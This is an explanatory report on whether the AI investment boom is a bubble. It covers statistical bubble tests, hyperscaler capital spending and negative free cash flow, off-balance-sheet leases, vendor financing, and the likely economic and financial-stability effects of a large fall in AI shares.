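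An industry's sales growth did not help predict which US industries would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. This weakens the most common argument against an AI bubble, which is that the companies' revenue is growing quickly. Industries with fast-growing sales have crashed too, presumably because investors had expected even faster growth.

### Statistical tests for an AI bubble

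Other researchers look for a bubble in the movement of prices. If investors hold an overpriced share only because they expect to resell it, the overpriced part must keep growing about as fast as the return they demand, or they would sell. The price then tends to rise by larger amounts the higher it gets. Ordinary share prices behave more like a random walk, in which the next change doesn't depend on the current level. The usual tests estimate

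change in price = α + β × previous price + effect of recent changes + noise

over many overlapping periods. They signal "explosive" growth when β is clearly above zero. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of methods for judging the AI boom, notes a weakness of these tests: prices can also grow explosively because profits do, especially in young technologies (*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives this as their main limitation).

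Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated share prices in an economy that adopts a major new technology and has no bubble. A sound test for bubbles should give a false alarm 5% of the time. The most widely used test gave a false alarm in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to prices relative to dividends.

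They then estimated how much of the movement in actual share prices came from technology, using productivity, investment in information technology and patents, and tested the remainder for explosive growth. They found it from December 1999 to March 2000, the last months before the dot-com crash, but not in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result for AI is weaker evidence than the one for the dot-com years. A bubble can itself cause companies to invest more and file more patents. The method would treat that extra investment as real progress and so subtract part of the bubble. This matters a great deal when the suspected excess is data-centre spending. The study also ends before the much larger spending of 2026. It found signs of explosive growth in the individual shares of Apple and Tesla.

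Sarkar and Wells reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They adjusted the test for changes in share price volatility over time and applied it to twelve large technology and chip companies. They found widespread "exuberance", strongest in the current period for Alphabet and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips.

But their method does not subtract growth in profits, so it is better understood as a test for unusually fast price rises, whatever their cause. It dates Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024, but the shares reached a higher price that November. An investor who had read "bubble" as "overpriced" would have sold one of the best investments of the period. Nvidia's profits have also grown more than its share price since 2022.

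### Spending, commitments and cash

The case for a bubble rests mostly on how much companies are spending. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. In July 2026 the same site put the expected total for 2026 at $745 billion (Morales, 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*). Alphabet alone expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

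Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also signed contracts for later years, worth more than $3 trillion by Bloomberg's count at the end of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Future leases make up $1.3 trillion and other orders $1.9 trillion. Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion.

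The $1.3 trillion total includes some items unrelated to AI, such as content licences, and some of the leases run for 30 years. If the leases averaged 20 years, the total would come to about $65 billion a year, much less than the companies' yearly capex. The commitments matter mainly because they are hard to cancel. A company can stop ordering chips if demand disappoints, but it still has to pay rent on a building it has promised to lease.

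Meta's short lease on its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana carries a long-term risk. The Chinese news site iFeng (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal analysis, reported that Meta agreed to rent the site for four years from 2029, with options to stay for up to 20. Meta has promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves early. It considers this unlikely, so it does not record the guarantee as a debt on its balance sheet.

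The spending has also used up cash. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash from its operations minus capital expenditure, was –$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and –$9.1 billion in the third, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). In the third quarter, its operations brought in $42.3 billion, and it spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of debt to cover the gap and add to its reserves.

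The fourth quarter is likely to be worse. Alphabet needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan for the year. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, its free cash flow will be between –$21 billion and –$31 billion.

Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, for the first time. It still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no danger of running out. But Phillips (2026) points out in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to finance it. Investors were already less willing that month. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after its results, and Alphabet's fell nearly 13%, a loss of more than $500 billion according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026).

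A company can be profitable while its free cash flow is negative, because it pays for a data centre at once but subtracts the cost from its profits gradually. Alphabet's operating income was $40.6 billion in the third quarter, 30% more than a year earlier. Any business that invests heavily in something worthwhile can have negative free cash flow for a while. Whether the data centres are worthwhile depends on what they will earn.

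### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money that AI developers pay their suppliers first came from those suppliers. Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. Nvidia has made similar deals. According to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, Oracle told investors in October that it planned to use financing from suppliers and advance payments from customers so that it would need less of its own cash.

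Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $2.5 billion to make. The chip maker reports a $7.5 billion profit and owns shares worth $10 billion, but it has $2.5 billion less cash. It has in effect paid $2.5 billion for a stake that will be valuable if the developer succeeds and worthless if it fails. If it fails, the chip maker will have lost $2.5 billion on a deal it first reported as a $7.5 billion profit.

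Such deals are harmless as long as the developer's own customers eventually pay enough. They become dangerous when investors treat the chip maker's sales as proof of demand for AI, because the chip maker itself funded some of those sales.

Anthropic is relying on future customers to meet its obligations. At the end of October 2026, it had annualized revenue of $81 billion and $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year. Its revenue must grow by a third just to cover that, before it pays its staff. Its suppliers are counting on these commitments as part of their own future revenue.

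### How much revenue must the spending earn?

The revenue needed to justify a year's capex depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. Let K be the amount spent, n the number of years in which the equipment earns money, r the yearly return that investors require, and m the part of each dollar of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff. The spending breaks even if

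yearly revenue = K × r ÷ (1 – (1 + r)^–n) ÷ m

If a company buys $100 of chips that last five years and requires a 10% return, it needs about $26 a year after running costs. At a margin of 60%, that takes $44 of revenue a year. If the chips last only three years, it needs $67 of revenue a year.

The 60% margin is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Google Cloud, which rents out Alphabet's computing power, had an operating margin of 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026, after subtracting the yearly cost of its equipment. This formula counts that cost separately. Without it, Google Cloud's margin would be about 60% if equipment took up about 24 cents of each dollar of revenue.

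The table applies the formula to the $745 billion that the four companies expected to spend in 2026. Chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre, so the last column assumes that the other half pays for buildings and power equipment that last 15 years.

| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue needed if everything wears out with the chips | Yearly revenue needed if half lasts 15 years |
|---|---|---|
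| 3 years | $499 billion | $331 billion |
| 4 years | $392 billion | $277 billion |
| 5 years | $328 billion | $245 billion |
| 6 years | $285 billion | $224 billion |
| 8 years | $233 billion | $198 billion |

In the more realistic last column, the required revenue rises by almost half if chips last three years instead of six. A chip may still work after six years, but newer chips do more for the same electricity, so customers will pay less over time to use the old one. Its useful life ends when the rent no longer covers the running costs. Even old chips can earn money for a long time if demand for computing stays ahead of supply, but they may lose their value quickly if supply catches up.

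The revenue needed also depends on the other assumptions. With five-year chips, a required return of 15% raises it from $245 billion to $291 billion, and a margin of 40% raises it to $368 billion.

The same uncertainty affects the profits companies report today. Half of the $745 billion, about $373 billion, is for chips. If the companies spread this cost over six years, they subtract $62 billion a year from their profits. If the chips turn out to last three years, the companies should have been subtracting $124 billion a year.

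If chips last five years and the last column's assumptions hold, the capex of 2025 and 2026 together must earn about $380 billion a year. If the four companies spend as much in 2027 as in 2026, that rises to about $625 billion a year. These figures somewhat overstate what AI has to earn, because some of the capex is for other purposes, such as Amazon's warehouses. AI can also pay for itself by increasing advertising revenue, without anyone buying an AI product.

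### Is AI revenue growing fast enough?

Revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that experienced forecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (a recent period's revenue extended to a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By his count, it reached $100 billion in July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts it at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

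Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion in early October, some $20 billion less than previously reported (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and the company's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

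The latest revenue figures add up to about $131 billion, a quarter more than in August. If revenue kept growing by a quarter every three months, it would reach about $320 billion in a year. That is still fast, but well below the pace of early 2026, when revenue more than tripled in eight months. Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

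These totals aren't directly comparable with the $380 billion above, because the developers spend part of their revenue on other costs and the companies that own the data centres have many other AI customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its profit margin widened. Its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described demand from AI developers, banks and other businesses as "extraordinary", according to iFeng. Building more capacity is usually sensible when demand exceeds supply.

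However, AI developers pay for some of this computing with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, part of the demand would disappear even if ordinary customers were still interested. Today's profits could therefore be too high to last. One commentator told Fortune (2026) in March that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves". If so, the spenders' large profits are weak evidence against a bubble.

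It is also unclear how much AI has helped the businesses that pay for it. Wikipedia's *AI bubble* cites a study published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026, in which 90% of firms reported no effect on their workplace or productivity. Executives in the study expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%. These answers may already be out of date, because AI revenue has risen about fourfold since the start of 2026.

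The economist Servaas Storm went further in December 2025, arguing that making AI models ever larger "must fail" and that the data-centre bubble would pop (Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*). The following April, Storm (2026), in *Russell’s Teapot*, listed four signs that the bubble had peaked, including cash shortages at AI companies and a growing price war. But AI shares and revenue both rose a great deal afterwards, so April was not the peak. Google Cloud's wider margin is also evidence against a damaging price war. The free cash flow figures since then give more support to his concern about cash.

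The figures suggest that the spending could pay off if revenue at least doubles each year for about the next two years. If revenue stayed flat for even one year, the companies would have far more computing power than their customers were paying for. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn is therefore more worrying than the size of the capital spending alone.

### Signs of a market peak

On 8 June 2026, Bank of America advised clients to "take profits" on US shares. About 70% of the signs it watches for before a bear market (a long, large fall in share prices) were present. That was close to the average at past market peaks, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper. The signs include consumer confidence, company takeovers and how easily businesses can borrow.

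Bank of America's strategist Savita Subramanian found that the S&P 500 was expensive on 17 of 20 measures, and more expensive than during the dot-com bubble on eight of them. The gap in returns between the best and worst technology shares was the widest since just before the crash of 2000. The bank expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to approach 100% of their operating cash flow by the end of 2026, up from 40% in 2023. Alphabet's had already reached 121% in the third quarter.

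The 70% figure is less precise than it sounds. If it is the average at past peaks, some peaks came with fewer signs and others with more. To judge the warning, an investor would also need to know how often 70% of the signs appeared without a peak. The 20 valuation measures overlap, because nearly all of them compare the same share prices with something else.

Following the advice has so far cost investors little. On 4 December the S&P 500 was about 3% below its mid-May level, so an investor who sold in June missed the summer's gains but avoided the autumn's losses.

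The investment firm GMO (2026) used different signs. In January it wrote that three typical features of a bubble's peak were "not yet evident": a collapse of the most speculative shares, much better returns from high-quality companies, and a slower rise in the whole market. AI shares fell sharply in October while the rest of the S&P 500 rose, and at the end of November the index was below its early October level. The market then looked more like GMO's description of a peak than it had in January, although one bad autumn is weak evidence.

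### Is it 1997 or 1999?

Many investors ask which year of the internet boom the present resembles. The answer matters because US technology shares had large gains ahead in 1997 but were close to their peak by the end of 1999. Lichtenberg reported on the dispute in May 2026.

Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI compared the market to 1999, because friends, doctors and taxi drivers were talking about AI shares. Goldman Sachs found that recent winners had risen 25% in three months, one of the fastest rises on record. The S&P 500 had done poorly after similar surges in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021. The typical company in the index was 13% below its high for the year, even as the index set records.

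Dan Niles, a fund manager and former chip analyst, compared the market to that of 1997, because he thought data centre construction had years to run. Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial said the Nasdaq-100 had gained about 140% since the release of ChatGPT, compared with 1,090% between Netscape's debut and the peak in March 2000. Counting from the release of Netscape's browser in December 1994, the earlier gain was about 60% a year, against 28% since ChatGPT. Technology shares were also much cheaper relative to expected profits than in 2000.

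Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley rejected the comparison and called the rally "an earnings story". He expected the S&P 500 to end 2026 at 8,000, but on 4 December the index was almost 9% below that.

Both sides assume that AI shares will follow the path of internet shares, and disagree only about how far along they are. Buchbinder's figures show only that AI shares have risen less than internet shares did before their crash. Shares can fall without first rising that much. Most of the industries that crashed in the study by Greenwood and colleagues had first gained far less than 1,090%.

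Investors who try to predict when a bubble will end can miss gains by selling too early or lose money by selling too late. Robert Shiller, an economist known for his work on bubbles, warned in December 1996 that US shares were too expensive. Prices then doubled before they fell.

### How a technology can succeed while its investors lose

AI companies' shares could be overpriced even if AI changes the economy. Sarkar and Wells list earlier technologies whose shares boomed and collapsed, including railways in the 1840s, radio in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. All three went on to be used almost everywhere.

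One reason is that investors can overvalue a group of competitors even if they are right about the whole industry. Suppose AI will eventually earn $100 billion a year in profit, and five companies are competing for it. Investors in each company believe their company will earn $40 billion. The five share prices are then based on $200 billion of profit, twice what the industry will earn. Even if AI earns the full $100 billion, the group's shares could lose half their value.

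Competition can also pass the benefits to customers. If several companies build too many data centres, they have to cut prices to fill them. Businesses then get cheap computing and use more of it, while the companies that built the data centres earn less than they expected. Internet users benefited in this way from the cables that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s, but many of the investors who paid for them lost their money.

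Even a company that survives and grows can be a bad investment if investors pay too much for its shares. Cisco's shareholders lost money over the fourteen years after 1999, although much of the internet ran on its equipment.

Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, thinks AI will pay off as cars and televisions did, but adds that "most people involved in them didn't do well".

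## What would a large fall in AI shares do to the economy and to AI development?

If a fall in AI shares reduced the S&P 500 by about a fifth, lower household spending would probably reduce US output by about 1%. If companies also cut data-centre spending back to its 2025 level, output would fall by perhaps another half a percent. A crisis like that of 2008 would also require heavy losses among lenders who depend on short-term borrowing, and most official assessments don't predict that. AI developers that rely on investors' money would have to shrink or find new backers, but the chips already in data centres would mostly keep running.

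### How far would the index fall?

The five companies make up about 30% of the S&P 500. If their shares fall by 40% and all other shares hold their value, the index falls by 0.30 × 40%, or 12%. If the other shares also fall by 15%, that adds 0.70 × 15%, or 10.5 percentage points, for a total fall of 22.5%.

The table compares these cases with a repeat of the dot-com crash. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the S&P 500 lost 49% and the Nasdaq Composite lost 78%. If the five companies lost 78% today, the rest of the S&P 500 would have to lose about 37% for the whole index to fall 49%. The dollar amounts assume the index is worth about $65 trillion, based on the five companies' July values.

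| Five companies | Other shares | S&P 500 | Level, starting from 7,300 | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –40% | 0% | –12% | 6,420 | $8 trillion |
| –40% | –15% | –22.5% | 5,660 | $15 trillion |
| –78% | –37% | –49% | 3,720 | $32 trillion |

The first fall would only return the index to its July 2025 level, and the second to roughly its September 2024 level. The third would do far more harm, mostly because of what would happen to the companies outside the five.

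Other companies' shares don't have to fall when AI shares do. When AI shares fell by more than 13% in October 2026, the rest of the index gained 8%. But investors who have borrowed to buy shares can spread a fall to other companies. Suppose a hedge fund owns $100 million of shares, half of it bought with borrowed money. If prices fall by 20%, its shares are worth $80 million and its own money shrinks from $50 million to $30 million. To bring its debt back to half of its holdings, it must sell $20 million of shares, which may include shares in companies that have nothing to do with AI.

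The Bank of England found in July that leverage in equity markets had risen significantly since December 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In the United States, hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, according to the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, as summarised by the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### Households would spend less

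People spend a little less when their shares lose value. In a 2021 paper, the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek compared US counties whose residents owned different amounts of shares. They estimated that households spend about 3.2 cents less per year for each dollar of share wealth they lose.

If US households own two-thirds of the S&P 500, directly or through funds and pensions, the 22.5% fall would cost them nearly $10 trillion. They would then cut their spending by about $310 billion a year, or about 1% of the US's roughly $32 trillion annual output. The 12% fall would reduce spending by about 0.5% of output and the 49% fall by about 2%.

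Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reached a similar estimate for the worst case. She wrote in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a stock-market crash on the scale of the one in 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion and reduce US growth by about 2 percentage points, not counting any fall in investment.

The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Lower household spending alone would therefore probably not cause a recession after either of the two smaller falls, but it would leave little growth after a repeat of 2000.

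The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households, so most of the direct losses would fall on people who can afford them. But their spending supports other people's jobs. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that changes in share wealth affected employment in local businesses such as shops and restaurants.

### Companies would build fewer data centres

Investment in AI "currently accounts for a substantial share of economic growth", according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. His figure overstates the contribution because it doesn't subtract imports, and the United States buys many of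 its chips and servers from Asia.

The capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta rises from about $410 billion to $745 billion in 2026. The increase of $335 billion is about 1% of US output. A rough estimate is that this adds about 0.5 percentage points to US growth, if half of the increase goes to imports and to data centres abroad.

Growth depends on the change in spending, not on its level. If the four companies spent $745 billion again in 2027, they would build as many data centres as in 2026, but their 0.5-point contribution to growth would disappear. If they went back to $410 billion, they would subtract about 0.5 points, a swing of about one point from 2026. Builders and equipment makers who lost work would then spend less too.

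The IMF's forecast already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, but it doesn't describe a crash. The leases and orders that companies have already signed would soften the first year of a slump but leave those companies paying for capacity they didn't need.

Other countries would suffer as well. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of the world's net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach, so exporters such as South Korea and Taiwan have few other large customers.

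### How companies borrow to build data centres

By October 2026, borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reported that the total for 2026 may exceed $800 billion. Such debt made up about 31% of the safer bonds that companies outside finance issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023.

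The simplest arrangement is an ordinary company bond. If Alphabet sells a bond to pay for a data centre, it must repay the money whatever happens to the building, and it can use its advertising income to do so. Default is therefore unlikely, but bondholders can still lose money if investors demand a higher yield. A 20-year bond falls in price by about 11% when its yield rises from 5% to 6%.

Large bond sales have already raised the hyperscalers' borrowing costs in dollars and euros. Lagarde (2026), the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), told members of the European Parliament in November that the effects on similar companies' bonds had so far been small and temporary. She expected AI companies to borrow much more in the coming years.

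A hyperscaler can also rent a data centre from a separate company that exists only to own it. That company borrows the money and repays its lenders from the rent. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site works this way, through a joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the venture's bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%. Meta didn't have to record the debt as its own.

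The lenders' main risk is that the tenant leaves before the loan is repaid. Suppose a project company borrows $8 billion at 6.58% and repays it in equal instalments over 20 years. After four years it still owes about $7.1 billion. If the tenant then leaves and the site is worth only $4 billion, the lenders are about $3.1 billion short.

Meta's guarantee, which Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts at $28 billion, moves that loss from the lenders to Meta. Meta would have to pay when it had decided it didn't need the computing power, and its own AI business would probably be doing badly at that point.

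Smaller cloud companies often borrow against their chips, and many turn to private credit. Yicai reports that chip designers sometimes guarantee the chips' future value so that lenders will accept the chips as collateral. In a slump, a designer that gave such a guarantee could lose new orders and also have to compensate lenders for the falling value of chips it had already sold.

### How large are the hidden commitments?

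US accounting rules don't require a company to record a lease as a liability until it starts using the asset. According to the rating agency Moody's, the five largest US hyperscalers had committed to $969 billion in future data-centre rent at the end of 2025. Of that, $662 billion was for sites they had not yet started using, so it was not on their balance sheets. That $662 billion was more than their combined adjusted debt.

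The totals have grown since then. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies, and the ECB counted more than $4 trillion at eight. Most of the difference may come from Anthropic, which the ECB included and which had commitments of about $900 billion at the end of October.

Neither total measures how much lenders could lose. Some of the contracts are between companies in the same group. If Anthropic promises to rent computing power from Alphabet, and Alphabet promises to rent the building from someone else, both commitments cover much of the same capacity. The totals also include payments for chips and services that the companies will use profitably if demand holds up.

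The leases leave the companies with less room to cut costs than their recorded debts suggest. In the ECB's pessimistic case, as Lichtenberg describes it, earnings disappoint while the leases gradually move onto the balance sheets. The companies would then have more recorded debt and less income to pay it with, and rating agencies would downgrade them.

Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles back onto its balance sheet. The accounting is similar, but Citigroup acted quickly to prevent downgrades and forced sales, whereas a data-centre lease comes onto the books on a known date and the tenant pays for it over many years.

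### Who would bear the losses?

Much of the risk reaches the banks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, project companies, private-credit funds and utilities involved in this kind of finance. A 5% loss would be about $50 billion, a little less than JPMorgan Chase alone earns in a normal year. A 20% loss, or $200 billion, would be far more serious, but it would require trouble at borrowers as strong as the hyperscalers.

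Insurers, pension funds and investment funds hold much of the rest through bonds and private credit. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that complex financing could make it harder to tell who would bear the losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). Even if the losses are moderate, lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to all of them.

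The ECB has compared US private credit with subprime mortgages, the home loans to risky borrowers that set off the 2008 crisis. Subprime loans equaled 10.9% of US output in 2006. Private credit is similar in dollars but only about half as large relative to today's economy, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. Private credit only partly overlaps with AI debt, because private-credit funds also lend to many companies outside AI and the hyperscalers' bonds are not private credit. Public debt for advanced computing adds about $1.1 trillion, or about 3.4% of US output.

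The damage from a fall depends more on how lenders fund themselves than on the size of the market. In 2008, many holders of mortgage debt had bought it with money borrowed for days or weeks. When their own lenders refused to renew those loans, they had to sell at any price, which caused losses for other holders of similar debt. The ECB says private-credit funds borrow little and mostly have long-term money, so they can usually wait for a borrower to recover. In May it simulated a "severe shock" to private credit and found "limited" direct losses for euro-area institutions, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

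Share funds are more exposed to sudden withdrawals. ECB economists wrote in August that if investors withdrew money during a sharp fall, managers might have to sell shares, which would push prices down and cause more withdrawals. According to Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely*, much of the euro area's exposure is to the "Magnificent Seven", so European savers would share the losses directly.

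### Why do official assessments differ?

The clearest scenario comes from the IMF, which in October 2025 modelled a moderate fall in AI shares together with tighter credit and found that global growth would be 0.4% lower than in its main forecast. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) repeated the result in January and estimated that US shares might be overvalued by about half as much as in the dot-com years. Gopinath estimates a much larger loss, mainly because she assumes a fall as deep as the one after 2000, so the two estimates are compatible.

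The assessments also depend on when they were written. Aldasoro and colleagues thought in January 2026 that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". Until then the large companies had paid for most of their data centres out of their own cash flow, though the BIS authors expected borrowing to take over. It soon did, and by the third quarter both Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow. The ECB's comparison with subprime in November reflects this change, which also makes the January judgement less reassuring than when it appeared.

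Central banks also differ on whether they expect AI shares to fall on their own. The Bank of England warned of a "sharp market correction" in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) considered a worse combination, in which the war in the Middle East made several weaknesses, including private credit, more likely to cause trouble at once. In July, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, the Bank still thought a hypothetical fall in AI shares could cause a "sharp" correction, particularly in the United States.

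A fall in AI shares would be harder to cushion if inflation were high, because central banks would be more reluctant to cut interest rates. Central Banking's *Europe's stability at risk if AI bubble bursts* reports that ECB officials had the same concern. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1% between early 2001 and mid-2003, which helped keep the 2001 recession mild. In late 2026 the major central banks are raising rates, and investors expect further increases, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Central banks could still reverse course if shares collapsed.

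There is more agreement about banks. British banks passed the Bank of England's stress tests in December 2025, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The Federal Reserve considers US banks sound. The ECB does not think euro-area banks have material direct exposure to AI assets, though funds and other lenders could pass losses on to them.

About 87% of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its November report named AI as a risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the 34% of fund managers who put an AI bubble first in Bank of America's November survey, because the Federal Reserve's contacts could name several risks and were also thinking of cyberattacks and complex financing.

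In the autumn of 2026, chip shares fell by 27% in about six weeks and Alphabet lost more than $500 billion of value in a day. In mid-November the Federal Reserve found that the extra yield over government bonds had changed little for safer company bonds and risen only slightly for riskier ones. These falls therefore didn't disrupt credit markets in their first weeks, although a longer fall that forced companies to cancel data centres might.

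### Which AI developers depend on investors?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could keep developing AI without new money from investors, because they earn large profits from other businesses. At the third quarter's rate, Alphabet's operations bring in about $169 billion a year. If it could not borrow or sell new shares, it could spend that much on data centres without touching its savings. It would have to drop its plan to spend $300 billion in 2027, but could still spend almost twice the roughly $91 billion it spent in 2025. It would have less to spend if the slump also hurt its cloud business.

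Anthropic and OpenAI have no older business to fall back on. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its October level, the company would need at least $27 billion a year from investors or lenders just to meet its purchase commitments and leases. OpenAI's revenue is lower and had already stopped growing in the autumn.

A fall in share prices makes it more expensive for AI developers to raise money by selling shares. A developer worth $1 trillion can raise $30 billion by selling a stake of about 3%. If its value falls to $400 billion, it must sell about 7%. Most existing owners would accept the larger sale if the alternative were bankruptcy. Raising money becomes much harder if investors doubt that the developer will ever cover its costs, because no price would then seem low enough to them.

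Whether a company survives a crash can depend on how much cash it has. Amazon sold about €690 million of bonds in February 2000, just before the market peaked. Its shares then lost more than 90% of their value, but the company had enough money to keep going until it made a profit.

Suppliers might also rescue a developer. Amazon and Alphabet would have good reason to let Anthropic pay them later, because they own part of it. They would still report losses if Anthropic's value fell, because they count changes in the value of their stakes as part of their income. If a developer's value fell from $1 trillion to $400 billion, a company that owned 10% of it would report a $60 billion loss on its stake, even if its own customers had spent as much as before.

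### What would happen to the chips and data centres?

Owners would keep most chips running even if they had lost money on them. In the earlier example, $100 of chips that last five years needed $44 of revenue a year, of which about $18 went on running costs such as electricity and staff. Suppose a glut of computing power cuts that revenue to $25. The owner can no longer recover the $100, but keeping the chips on still brings in about $7 a year after running costs. Shutting them down would make sense only if revenue fell below $18, about 60% less than the original $44.

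If the owner goes bankrupt, someone else can buy the chips cheaply. If the chips bring in $25 of revenue a year, $7 is left after running costs, which makes them worth about $28 to a buyer who wants a 10% return over five years. A lender who had advanced $70 against them would lose $42. The new owner could make a profit at rents that had bankrupted the old one, so a crash that hurt lenders would also give AI developers cheap computing power.

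An unfinished data centre without chips or a grid connection earns nothing, and companies would have little reason to hurry to finish one during a glut. They would probably complete the sites closest to opening and abandon or delay the others.

### Would AI progress slow?

AI progress would probably slow, but computing power would keep growing unless spending almost stopped. If the four companies halved their capital expenditure in 2027, they would still spend about $370 billion, 90% of what they spent in 2025. Newer chips also do more work per dollar, so the companies might well add more computing power than they did in 2025.

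The largest training projects would be more vulnerable than services that run on existing models. A developer short of money can keep serving customers with its current models, but training a new one means paying for months of computing before it brings in any revenue. Developers would probably postpone their most expensive training runs first. Those with profitable parent companies would have less reason to wait, so research could end up in fewer companies.

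The internet kept spreading after the dot-com crash. About half of US adults used it in 2000 and about 61% did in 2003, according to the Pew Research Center. People could keep using networks that investors had already paid for. AI users could also keep using existing models and chips, but improving the models takes new spending every year, so a lack of capital would probably slow AI research more than it slowed internet adoption.

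The effects of a 40% fall in AI shares would also depend on its cause. If competition had made AI too cheap to be very profitable, customers would use more of it and developers would still have a reason to improve it. If customers had found AI less useful than they had hoped, even companies with plenty of cash would cut back their spending on it.
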